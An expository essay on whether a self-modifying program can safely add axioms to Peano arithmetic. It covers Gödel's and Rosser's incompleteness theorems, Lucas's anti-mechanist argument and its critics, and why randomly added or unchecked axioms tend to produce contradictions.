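# Whether a Self-Modifying Program Can Safely Extend Its Own Axioms

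## Formal systems, consistency and truth

A self-modifying program can rewrite its own code. Some designs use formal proof: the program derives consequences from a list of axioms by fixed rules and acts on the results. The axioms are part of the code, so the program can change them too. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such list that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered, and adding axioms seems the obvious remedy. Whether a program can do so safely is a question for mathematical logic and for agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning agents.

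A program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It checks every finite string of symbols, in order, to see whether it is a correct proof, and prints the last line of each one that is. To settle a statement A, the program runs until A or its negation, ¬A, appears in the output.

Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in Peano arithmetic (PA), so a program waiting for a proof either way will wait forever. Goodstein sequences provide an example. Each sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result in base 3 in the same way, changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and the process continues with larger bases. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins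 4, 26, 41, 60 and grows enormous before it comes down. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0, but he used methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* recounts. PA cannot prove the negation either, because PA's axioms are true and the negation is false. The program's output never shows that the wait is hopeless. The program could stop waiting and add either Goodstein's theorem or its negation to its axioms without creating a contradiction, even though the negation is false.

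### Theories and their theorems

A theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms and rules of inference such that a program can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by the rules, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, the next number (Sx means x + 1), addition, multiplication, and "less than", along with the usual logical symbols.

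PA begins with a few plain axioms. Zero is not the successor of anything, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), and there are similar rules for multiplication and order. Then comes induction, which supplies one axiom for every formula A(x):

A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx)) → ∀x A(x)

This makes infinitely many axioms, but a program can still recognise each one. *Incompleteness and Computability* (Zach, 2025) describes the check. The program strips off the outer quantifiers, reads the formula A from the conclusion, and tests whether the premise matches it.

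For example, PA can prove by induction that no number is its own successor. Let A(x) be "x ≠ Sx". A(0) holds because zero is not a successor. If x ≠ Sx, then Sx ≠ SSx, because different numbers have different successors. By induction, A(x) holds for every x. "No number is its own successor" is therefore a theorem of PA, and "some number is its own successor" is *refutable* in PA, meaning that PA proves its negation.

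Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has no induction, only the plain axioms and one more, that every number except 0 is a successor. Q can prove any particular sum, such as 2 + 2 = 4, but it cannot prove that no number is its own successor. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) shows why by adding one extra object, Augustus Caesar, to the natural numbers. Caesar's successor is Caesar, any sum with Caesar in it is Caesar, and so is any product, unless the other factor is 0. All of Q's axioms hold in this structure, where something is its own successor, and also in the ordinary numbers, where nothing is. Anything Q proves must be true in both structures, so Q neither proves nor refutes the sentence, which is therefore called *undecided* in Q.

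A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Q is consistent, because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and the rules of inference lead from truths only to truths. A theory is *sound* if all its arithmetical theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. PA is sound. Soundness implies consistency, but the converse fails: Q with the extra axiom "some number is its own successor" is consistent, as Caesar's structure shows, and it is unsound. (Arithmetic can express a theory's consistency in one sentence, but not its soundness, because no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.)

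A theory is *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is an example. If a theory is both complete and consistent, a program can decide any sentence A by listing theorems until A or ¬A appears. As Zach points out, one of them always does.

### What follows from one contradiction

Suppose a theory proves some sentence A and also proves ¬A. Let B be any sentence at all. Then the theory proves B:

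1. A (a theorem)
2. ¬A (a theorem)
3. A or B (from line 1)
4. B (from lines 3 and 2)

Line 3 is valid because an "or" sentence needs only one true half. Line 4 is valid because line 2 rules out the first half. B need not share any subject with A, so a contradiction about prime numbers is enough to prove 0 = 1. So a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove, and in particular exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. Paraconsistent logics block the derivation by rejecting one of its steps, but PA uses classical logic, which allows them all.

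Inconsistency is a serious problem for a program that acts on its proofs. A program might, for example, install a patch to its own code only after proving that the patch will never erase its backups. If its theory is sound, this requirement screens out dangerous patches. An inconsistent theory, however, can prove every patch both safe and dangerous, even one that erases the backups immediately, so the program's behavior depends on which proof it finds first. The proof checker still works correctly, since each step follows the rules. Even a careful logician can make this mistake. Gottlob Frege designed a system from which he meant to derive all of arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that its assumptions were inconsistent.

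### When an addition is consistent

There is an exact condition for adding an axiom without causing a contradiction. For any theory T and sentence A:

T with A added is consistent exactly when T does not refute A.

Heck proves an equivalent statement, with A and ¬A exchanged. If T proves ¬A, then T with A added proves both A and ¬A. Conversely, if T with A added proves a contradiction, then T alone proves "if A, then a contradiction", and therefore ¬A. If T is already inconsistent, it refutes every statement, and adding axioms cannot make it consistent.

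If a consistent theory neither proves nor refutes A, the program can add either A or ¬A, but not both, and the resulting theory will be consistent. One of the two additions is false of the natural numbers, and being consistent does not determine which. Consistency is also hard to verify. A program can search for a refutation of A and reject A if it finds one. If it finds none, there may still be a refutation longer than any it has tried. No program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA refutes it.

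### Sentences about halting programs

Some sentences of arithmetic are safer to add as axioms than others, and a useful way to classify them comes from computing. The sentence "this program halts", about a particular program, says that there is a number n such that the program has stopped after n steps. For any given n, this can be checked mechanically by running the program for n steps. A sentence that says some number passes a mechanical check is a *Σ1 sentence*. The negation, "this program never halts", says that every number passes a mechanical check (after n steps the program is still running), so it is a *Π1 sentence*. Goodstein's theorem, as stated, has neither form, because it says that for every starting number there is some step at which the sequence reaches 0.

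Q is a weak theory, but it proves every true Σ1 sentence. If a program halts, it does so after finitely many steps, and the run can be written out line by line as a proof. The same is not true of Π1 sentences, because no finite run shows that a program never halts.

Let T be a theory that contains Q, meaning that it proves all of Q's axioms. If a Π1 sentence is false, its negation is a true Σ1 sentence, which T proves. T therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, so any Π1 sentence that T does not refute is true. The same does not hold for Σ1 sentences, because a consistent theory can contain a false axiom stating that some program halts when it in fact runs for ever. Logicians call a theory *1-consistent* if it proves no false Σ1 sentence. Every sound theory is 1-consistent, and every 1-consistent theory is consistent.

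### The first incompleteness theorem

In the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, Gödel's first theorem runs as follows.

*If T is a consistent theory that contains Q, then some sentence of T's language is undecided in T.*

The theorem fails if any one of its hypotheses is dropped. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. Presburger arithmetic is consistent and complete, but it lacks multiplication and does not contain Q. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, complete and contains Q, but no program can decide which sentences belong to it, so it is not a theory in the sense used here. The theorem also applies to theories in other languages, such as set theory, as long as one can translate the axioms of Q into theorems of the theory.

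Gödel's own argument requires somewhat more than consistency and produces a specific undecided sentence. It begins by assigning a code number to every formula and proof. Checking whether one number codes a proof in T of the formula coded by another is mechanical, so a Σ1 sentence, written Prov(A) here, can express that some number codes a proof of A in T. In computing terms, Prov(A) means that a search for a proof of A halts.

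Next comes a lemma about self-reference. For any property that a formula can express, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if the code number of D has the property". (The formula behind this construction is real and can be written out. Heck reports from the logician George Boolos that a graduate student once did it, and that it took about six pages.) Applied to the property of being unprovable in T, the lemma yields the Gödel sentence G, for which

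T proves: G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

People often gloss G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises some caution, since the lemma shows only that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing. The equivalence is enough for the argument.

Suppose T proves G. Then Prov(G) is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it. Since T also proves G ↔ ¬Prov(G), it proves ¬G and is inconsistent. Hence a consistent T does not prove G.

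Now suppose T is 1-consistent and proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T also proves Prov(G). But T is consistent, so it has no proof of G, which makes Prov(G) a false Σ1 sentence. A 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 sentences, so T does not prove ¬G.

Rosser removed the stronger assumption by using a different sentence. His sentence R is equivalent in T to "for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code number". If a consistent T proved ¬R, that proof would have some code number p. T could then prove, by checking finitely many cases, that no number up to p codes a proof of R. It could also prove that any proof of R with a code above p has a proof of ¬R below it, namely the one coded by p. T would therefore prove R, which contradicts its consistency. If T proved R, a similar finite check would give a proof of ¬R.

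A sentence is undecided only relative to a theory. T cannot prove G, but T with G added as an axiom proves it in one line. G is also true whenever T is consistent, because G is equivalent to a Π1 sentence stating that a search for a proof of G in T never halts, and a consistent T has no such proof.

### The second incompleteness theorem

The sentence Con(T) is ¬Prov(0 = 1). It states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, or equivalently, that a program searching for such a proof never halts. Con(T) is a Π1 sentence of ordinary arithmetic. Solomon Feferman gave the following version of the second theorem.

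*Let T be a consistent theory that contains PA, and let Con(T) be built from a Σ1 formula that picks out T's axioms. Then T does not prove Con(T).*

The clause about how to build Con(T) is not pedantry. If one replaces "there is a proof" with Rosser's variant, "there is a proof and no earlier proof of the negation", the resulting "consistency" sentence is provable in T, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. With the ordinary notion of proof, three facts hold, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, uses to derive the theorem:

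1. If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
2. T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
3. T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).

The proof carries out the first half of Gödel's argument inside T. T proves G → ¬Prov(G), so by the first two facts it proves Prov(G) → Prov(¬Prov(G)). By the third it proves Prov(G) → Prov(Prov(G)). T therefore proves that if G is provable, then so are both Prov(G) and ¬Prov(G), and hence 0 = 1. By contraposition, T proves Con(T) → ¬Prov(G), which is equivalent in T to Con(T) → G. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which no consistent T does.

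Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives no reason to doubt Peano arithmetic (PA), which Gerhard Gentzen proved consistent in 1936 using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers and that PA cannot itself justify. Since PA is sound, its consistency statement, Con(PA), is true, but PA neither proves nor refutes it. A program whose theory T contains PA might search for a proof of Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, before trusting its axioms. The search can succeed only if T is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, while a consistent theory containing PA cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this limit from consistency to truth, since T proves "if T proves A, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves. To reason from Con(PA), a program must therefore add it, or something at least as strong, as a new axiom.

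## Why adding axioms by a rule does not escape incompleteness

A program that adds axioms by a rule is still subject to incompleteness. It can seem exempt because Gödel's theorems are about a fixed theory, while the program's theory keeps changing and may prove tomorrow what it cannot prove today. The program can settle the Gödel sentence of its present theory by adding it as an axiom. The enlarged theory has its own Gödel sentence, but the program can add that one too, and continue for as long as it runs.

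This reasoning fails for any program that computes its new axioms and never takes one back.

### Program and rule as one program

Suppose a program starts with a theory T₀ that contains Q, such as PA. A rule, also written as code, computes each new axiom from the current axioms and everything the program has proved so far. The rule is deterministic, takes no outside input, and never removes an axiom.

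The starting program and its rule together make up one larger program, whose code fixes everything it will ever do. This is true even if the rule can rewrite itself, because the old rule computes the new one. Turing (1950) asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules never change, and that learning changes only lesser rules, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". The axioms of a self-modifying program are lesser rules of this kind.

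Anyone can therefore list all the axioms the program will ever add by running a copy of it and recording each one. Let T* be the theory whose axioms are those of T₀ and everything on this list. A theory needs a mechanical check for whether a sentence is an axiom, and the list does not provide one, because a sentence that has not appeared yet may still appear later. A variant of a trick by the logician William Craig solves this. If the program adds A at step n of its run, let T* have the equivalent axiom "n = n and A" instead. We can check a sentence of this form by reading off n, running the program for n steps, and seeing whether it adds A at step n.

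T* contains Q, because the program keeps its original axioms. If the program's theory is consistent at every stage, T* is consistent too, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and the program would have had all of them by some stage. Rosser's form of the first incompleteness theorem then implies that some sentence is undecided in T*. The theory at each stage is part of T*, so no stage proves or refutes that sentence. Adding new rules of inference would not help either, because the result holds for every mechanical way of generating theorems of arithmetic, as Krajewski (1988) emphasises in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*

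Let T* be the theory made up of everything the program will ever accept. Anyone with the program's code can write down the Gödel sentence of T* before the program starts. The program could do this too, since a program can contain a description of its own code. But if it added that sentence as an axiom, T* would prove its own Gödel sentence and would therefore be inconsistent. The program can still safely add the Gödel sentence of its current theory, if that theory is sound.

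### A machine that adds its own Gödel sentences

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas discussed a machine of this type while arguing that minds are not machines. He argued that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system. If the system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a person can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

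Lucas considered the objection that a machine can construct Gödel sentences itself, since the construction is a standard procedure. A machine with what he called a "Goedelizing operator" would add the Gödel sentence G₀ of its theory T₀, then the Gödel sentence G₁ of T₀ with G₀ added, and so on without end. If T₀ is PA, all of these sentences are true, as are the iterated consistency statements equivalent to them. But a finite rule generates the whole infinite sequence, so the theory that contains all of G₀, G₁, G₂, … has a further Gödel sentence that is not in the sequence. Lucas noted that Gödel's original proof already covers axioms produced by fairly simple rules, and that Rosser extended it in 1936 to any set of axioms that a program can list.

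One could build a stronger operator that also adds the missing sentence. Lucas (2003), in his retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, describes this using ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The original operator covers every finite position, and the sentence it misses takes position ω, the first after all the finite ones. However far a new operator reaches, there is another position after it.

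Turing had answered arguments of this type in advance. He accepted that every machine answers some questions wrongly or not at all, but he said that finding such a question is only a "petty triumph" over that one machine, since another machine may answer it correctly. Lucas replied that it is enough to beat one machine at a time, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say that it is some definite machine, and whichever one they propose will fail on some question. He compared this to the natural numbers, where every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all of them.

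Turing is right that for any given question some program gives the correct answer, and Lucas is also right that no single consistent program answers them all. Self-modification joins many programs into a series in which each one answers a question that the last one missed. But if a rule generates the series, the whole series is a single program, so if it is consistent, it still can't answer every question.

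### Random choices

Lucas also allowed his machines a randomizing device, which might choose by counting how many radium atoms had decayed in the last half-minute. The device may choose only among operations that cannot lead to inconsistency. For example, it may pick any number to add to an equation, provided it adds the same number to both sides. It may also pick which theorem of Euclid to prove next, but it may not "prove" something false.

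With this restriction, randomness does not affect the argument. We can write all the permitted operations as rules of a formal system, which then proves everything the machine could prove under any series of choices. If the system is consistent, the machine cannot prove the system's Gödel sentence on any run.

The argument requires the machine's permitted operations to be consistent when taken all together. If the machine may add either an undecided sentence A or its negation, the formal system that permits both is inconsistent, and the argument does not apply. The machine may choose at random what to prove next, but not whether to add A or ¬A as a new axiom.

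The machine also cannot test each operation for consistency before permitting it, because no program can determine in every case whether a theory is consistent. Krajewski proves this by taking any machine M and building a second machine that runs M silently and prints 0 = 1 if M halts. The second machine is consistent exactly when M never halts, so a general test for consistency would also decide which machines halt, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. The designer therefore has to know in advance that the machine's operations are safe, as logicians know that the usual rules of inference are.

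The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that accepts unproved axioms provisionally. Lucas replied that a machine must proceed either by definite rules or at random. If it follows rules, it has a Gödel sentence. If it acts at random, nobody can use a Gödel sentence to outsmart it, but Lucas wrote that its performance is "not going to be a convincing parody of intelligent behaviour".

The second half of this dilemma is weak, because a machine can mix rules with random choices and still behave intelligently. Turing recommended a random element for learning machines, and gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or try numbers at random until one works. Guessing is sensible here because each guess is easy to check: for 81, 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. A program that guesses axioms has no such check,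 since no mechanical test can tell which undecided sentences are true. This is a better reason to distrust random axioms than how the machine's behaviour would look to an observer.

### What the argument says about minds

Lucas's conclusion about minds needs the further claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence of any consistent machine is true. The standard objection is that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To know that the sentence is true, a person must first know that the theory is consistent. *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (Raatikainen, 2020) traces this objection back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

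The conditional on its own gives people no advantage, because a theory that contains PA proves the same conditional about itself. Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (2003, first published in 1967) makes the point with a machine named Maud, which can carry out Gödel's argument about itself just as Lucas can.

People have good reasons to think that PA is consistent. But Raatikainen points out that confidence falls as theories become stronger, from PA to set theory, then to set theory with ever larger infinities. People may have no idea whether an unfamiliar theory is consistent. Someone who could always tell whether a theory was consistent could also settle every Π1 sentence S, because Q with S added is consistent exactly when S is true. Many open problems in mathematics are Π1 sentences, and there is no reason to think that people can always tell whether a theory is consistent.

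Lucas replied that people can argue informally for a system's consistency from outside it, and that they must assume their own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the obvious answer that people might have to assume they are consistent and still be inconsistent. Benacerraf concluded more modestly from Gödel's theorems that a person may be a machine but, if so, cannot find out which one. Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (2020) reports that most mathematical logicians think Lucas's argument fails.

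The objection also applies to programs that add Gödel sentences. The Gödel sentence of an inconsistent theory is false, because the theory proves it, and even elementary arithmetic refutes it, as Krajewski notes. A program with consistent axioms could therefore become inconsistent by adopting the Gödel sentence of another theory without knowing whether that theory was consistent.

### Gödel on where new axioms come from

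In *The modern development of the foundations of mathematics*, Gödel (1961) wrote that as mathematicians work out the axioms of their subject, new ones that do not follow logically from the old ones "again and again become evident" from the meaning of the basic concepts. Definitions cannot supply this meaning, because each definition uses other concepts and the chain has to stop somewhere. People must instead look more closely at the concepts and at how they use them, and Gödel hoped that the philosopher Edmund Husserl's phenomenology would provide a method for doing so.

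Gödel contrasted these axioms with arbitrary ones. If someone proves from arbitrary axioms that every natural number is a sum of four squares, a counterexample might still turn up, because the axioms might be inconsistent.

Gödel also said that a machine cannot imitate this process of finding new axioms evident. His theorems do not prove that, and elsewhere he was more careful. In a 1951 lecture, quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued only that either no finite rule produces all the axioms that people can find evident, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Krajewski reports that in 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that there might even be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, though nobody could prove that it was. Such a machine would add just the axioms that people find evident, and there would still be sentences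 it never decided.

### Where the argument stops

At any moment, a program has added only finitely many axioms to T₀, so its current theory is incomplete if consistent, wherever the axioms came from. The stronger claim, that some sentence will stay undecided however long the program runs, depends on the assumptions about the rule and can be false if one of them is false.

A program might get axioms from outside. Turing imagined a machine that counts "Everything that teacher says is true" among its established facts. The machine's code does not determine what the teacher will say, so running a copy of the machine alone would not list the machine's future axioms. If the teacher is another program, the two together form a single program, and the argument applies to that program. If no program could produce the teacher's statements, the argument fails. A teacher who answered every question of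 arithmetic correctly would eventually settle every arithmetical sentence, but the machine would then depend entirely on the teacher being right.

A program might also go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, flipping a coin to decide whether to add each sentence or its negation as an axiom. The program's code does not determine the result, and some infinite sequence of flips would produce a consistent and complete theory. However, the computer scientist Leonid Levin proved that there is no realistic hope of getting such a theory by chance.

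Finally, a program might withdraw axioms, as Rogers suggested. Then only the axioms it keeps for good matter. Running a copy of the program shows which axioms it adds, but not which ones it will keep, because it may withdraw an axiom even after a million steps. Gödel's method requires a set of axioms that a program can list, and in general no program can list the axioms that such a machine will never withdraw. This undermines Lucas's view that the method would work on this machine as on any other.

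## How random changes to axioms produce contradictions

Changing a single symbol in PA's axioms can make the theory contradictory, or leave it consistent but no longer about ordinary arithmetic. The 2006 blog post *Are small sentences of Peano arithmetic decidable?* (Mathematics and Computation) writes PA as six short formulas plus the induction scheme, which makes such changes easy to try.

### Changing one symbol

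The first axiom, ¬(Sx = 0), means that no successor is 0. Deleting the S gives ¬(x = 0), which means that no number is 0. Taking x to be 0 then gives ¬(0 = 0). Logic alone proves 0 = 0, so the contradiction involves no other axiom.

Deleting an S from induction also produces a contradiction. Without the S, the condition that A(x) always implies A(Sx) becomes the condition that A(x) always implies A(x), which is always true. The altered axiom therefore implies that anything true of 0 is true of every number. If A(x) is "x = 0", then every number is 0, including S0, which contradicts the first axiom.

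Other edits produce no contradiction. Suppose we change x + 0 = x to x + 0 = Sx. The new theory is consistent because its axioms are all true of the ordinary numbers if we read "x + y" as the ordinary sum plus 1 and "x · y" as y times (x + 1). Under this reading, x + 0 is x plus 1, as the new axiom requires, and x + Sy is still one more than x + y. Multiplication has to change too because PA defines it by repeated addition. Induction still holds because the numbers and their successors are the same as before. But the edited theory proves 2 + 2 = 5 and 2 · 2 = 6, so the symbol + no longer means addition.

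The blog post once contained a slip like this. Its list of axioms had x + 0 = 0 instead of x + 0 = x, until a reader commented that this was "a rather unusual axiom" and the author corrected it. The mistaken version is also consistent, because its axioms all hold if x + y is always y, and x · y is x except when y is 0. A program looking for a contradiction would therefore never have found the mistake, which the reader noticed by knowing what addition is.

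Each of these edits removes one axiom (or scheme) and adds another. The removal can't cause a contradiction, because any proof from the remaining axioms was already a proof in the old theory. The new axiom causes one exactly when the remaining axioms refute it. PA refutes x + 0 = Sx, because it proves that 0 + 0 is 0 and that 0 is not S0. A program that added x + 0 = Sx while keeping x + 0 = x would therefore become inconsistent, although replacing x + 0 = x with x + 0 = Sx is safe.

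### Adding sentences without checking them

A program might also add whole sentences at random. The simplest way is to draw any sentence of arithmetic and add it without checking. Suppose the draws are independent and PA refutes each one with probability at least p. The new theory can be consistent only if PA refutes none of the sentences drawn, so

chance of consistency after n draws ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ.

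If p is 0.01, the chance of consistency is at most about 0.37 after 100 draws and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

For most natural ways of drawing sentences, p is greater than zero. Joe Shipman (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, pointed out that a fixed fraction of PA's sentences begin with "0 = S0 and". PA refutes these whatever follows the "and". For example, if one in five of the sentences a program draws is an "and" sentence, and one in twenty of those has 0 = S0 as its first half, then PA refutes at least one draw in a hundred.

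*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler setting than arithmetic, equations about an unspecified operation ◇ that combines two things into one. It determines which of the 4,694 simplest equations, those that use ◇ at most four times, imply which others. Of these, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, which means that there is only one thing. A theory with an axiom that there are at least two things therefore refutes all 1,496, or about 32% of the list. If a program added ten equations drawn at random from the list to that theory, the chance that it would stay consistent is at most about 2%.

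Some of these equations are easy to spot. The equation x = y ◇ z forces everything to be identical, because the right side stays the same whatever x is. The equation

x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z)

has the same consequence, but it is much harder to see. As Bolan and colleagues report, every known proof of this came from a computer search, although they later turned one into a form that people can read.

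### Axioms that are safe separately but not together

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ gives only an upper limit, because axioms that PA does not refute one at a time can still contradict each other. An undecided sentence and its negation are the simplest example. The conflict can also be less obvious, as with these two sentences:

- ¬Con(PA), which says that PA is inconsistent.
- Con(PA + Con(PA)), which says that PA stays consistent when Con(PA) becomes an axiom.

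Adding ¬Con(PA), the false statement that PA is inconsistent, to PA gives a consistent theory because PA does not prove Con(PA). Adding Con(PA) also gives a consistent theory because PA is sound and Con(PA) is true.

Adding both sentences produces a contradiction. If a theory is consistent with an extra axiom, it is also consistent without it, and PA can prove this. PA can therefore derive Con(PA) from the second sentence, and Con(PA) contradicts the first.

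Comparing each new axiom only with the theory a program started from can miss contradictions. Two sentences can each be consistent with Peano arithmetic (PA) but inconsistent with it when both are added. If two copies of a program start with PA and each adds a different one of these sentences, both copies stay consistent, but merging their axioms produces a contradiction.

A new axiom has to be consistent with everything the program currently accepts, so checking the new axioms in pairs is not enough either. Suppose A and B are sentences such that adding either one to PA leaves the other undecided. Then PA is consistent with any two of A, B and "A and B are not both true", but not with all three.

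### Adding only undecided sentences

A safer way to add random axioms is to draw one sentence at a time and keep it only if the current theory neither proves nor refutes it. The theory then stays consistent however many axioms the program adds.

Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a procedure of this kind that Abram Demski devised to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The procedure repeatedly draws a sentence, favouring short ones, and skips any that contradicts the sentences already chosen or follows from them. The probability of a statement is the chance that the procedure ends up counting it as true.

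Hahn also shows that these choices can be unreasonable even though they are consistent. Suppose the procedure starts with an axiom saying that exactly 90 out of 100 otherwise unrelated statements are true. It accepts each statement or its negation with equal probability until it has accepted ten negations, which takes about 20 statements. After that it has to accept all the rest. Short statements tend to come up early, so the procedure gives them a probability of only about one half, when 90% would be more sensible. (Hahn's own example has 10¹⁰⁰ statements.)

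The bigger problem is that no program can carry out the check. Imagine a filter, a program that answers "accept" or "reject" for every sentence. We want it to accept every theorem of PA and reject every sentence that PA refutes, but we don't mind what it does with undecided sentences. Gödel's lemma about self-reference gives a sentence D for which

PA proves: D ↔ the filter rejects D.

The filter makes a mistake whether it accepts or rejects D. If it rejects D, PA can prove that it does by writing out the filter's run step by step. PA then proves D, so the filter has rejected a theorem. If the filter accepts D, PA can prove that too and therefore refutes D, so the filter has accepted a sentence that contradicts PA.

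No program can recognise undecided sentences in every case, because such a program would give us the filter we just ruled out. The filter could accept every undecided sentence and, for any other sentence, wait until a proof of the sentence or its negation turned up. The argument works for any consistent theory that contains Q, so the problem remains as a self-modifying program adds axioms. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences *computably inseparable*. According to *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023), this inseparability follows from work by Raymond Smullyan even for a very weak theory of arithmetic called R.

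*The probability of a computable output from a random oracle* (Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter, 2016) notes that no program can list all of PA's undecided sentences either. If one could, we could run it alongside programs that list the theorems and the refutable sentences. Every sentence would eventually appear on one of the three lists, so we could classify any sentence by waiting for it to appear.

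A program can still produce some undecided sentences. *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022) calls a theory "effectively extensible" if a program, given the axioms of any consistent extension of the theory, can find a sentence that the extension leaves undecided. PA has this property, because a program can write down the Rosser sentence R of any such extension. The program could then add R or ¬R based on a coin flip, write down the Rosser sentence of the new theory, and repeat. This never produces a contradiction. But R is true whenever the theory is consistent, so the program adds a false axiom every time it adds ¬R. After ten flips, the chance that all ten new axioms are true is 1 in 1,024.

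### Searching for a contradiction before adding a sentence

A program can also search for a refutation of a new sentence for a limited number of steps, and add the sentence if it finds none. The limit could be a billion, or any number the program can calculate from the sentence. This search immediately refutes sentences of the form "0 = S0 and …".

However, no time limit that a program can calculate is long enough for every sentence. A search with such a limit is a filter that always gives an answer, and as we have just seen, every such filter either rejects some theorem or accepts some refutable sentence. The search rejects a sentence only when it finds a refutation, so if the theory is consistent, the search never rejects a theorem. It must therefore accept some refutable sentence.

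We can also write down a specific sentence that causes problems. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) discusses a sentence that, for a consistent theory T and a chosen number n, means roughly "I have no proof in T of length n or less."

1. If the sentence had a proof that short, T could check the proof and conclude that the sentence is false. T would then be inconsistent, so there is no such proof.
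2. T can confirm this by checking every string up to length n, because there are only finitely many.
3. T therefore proves the sentence, but every proof is longer than n.

If a program adds the *negation* of this sentence to T, the new theory is inconsistent, but the program will not discover this by looking for short proofs of the original sentence. Even though the sentence is short, n can be enormous, since each extra digit makes n about ten times larger. A program could use such an axiom for years before it reached a contradiction.

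A contradiction can take a long time to find even without any axioms of arithmetic. *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers* (2020) shows that for any computable bound based on a sentence's length, some truths of pure logic have no proof within that bound. The negation of such a truth is contradictory, but a search that stops at the bound will not find the proof.

For sentences of any given length, a long enough limit exists because there are only finitely many of them, and one of those the theory refutes takes the longest to refute. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) gives a limit in terms of the busy beaver function, which measures how long a program of a given size can run before it halts. But no program can compute this function, and its values grow extremely fast. For one standard type of simple machine with only five internal states,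 the longest run that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Bolan and colleagues recount that an online collaboration had to analyse about 180 million machines to establish this.

A program that draws sentences with known probabilities can reduce the risk of accepting a refutable one by searching longer for refutations, and the risk approaches zero as the search limit grows. But no program can calculate in general how long a search it needs for a given level of risk. If it could, it could also decide whether PA refutes any particular sentence A that it might draw. It would choose a level of risk smaller than the chance of drawing A and search up to the corresponding limit. If it found no refutation of A, none would exist, because otherwise the chance of accepting a refutable sentence would be at least the chance of drawing A.

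In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay reach a more hopeful conclusion about a closely related problem, showing how to calculate a time after which a program that is still running will very probably never halt. But they assume a computable probability distribution for running times, and the search for refutations of random axioms need not follow any such distribution.

### The odds for ten random axioms

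In *paper announcements*, a 2009 message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, the mathematician Nik Weaver wrote that if you add ten random axioms to PA, the chance that the result is sound is only 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that it is consistent, however, is close to 1, or perhaps exactly 1, depending on what "random" means. Weaver thought there should be a way to make this rigorous.

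One way is to have the program draw a sentence and then flip a fair coin to decide whether to consider the sentence or its negation. One of the two is true, so a draw produces a true sentence half the time. The odds for ten new axioms then depend on how the program checks them:

| Check before adding | Chance that all ten are true | Chance that the result is consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 | At most (1 − p)¹⁰ |
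| Keep only undecided sentences | 1 in 1,024 | Exactly 1 |
| Search for a limited time | At least 1 in 1,024 | Less than 1, if any sentence can come up |

Both of Weaver's numbers are right if the program keeps only undecided sentences, but no program can do this for arbitrary draws. A time-limited search makes the remaining sentences somewhat more likely to be true, because it removes some false sentences and, if the theory is sound, no true ones.

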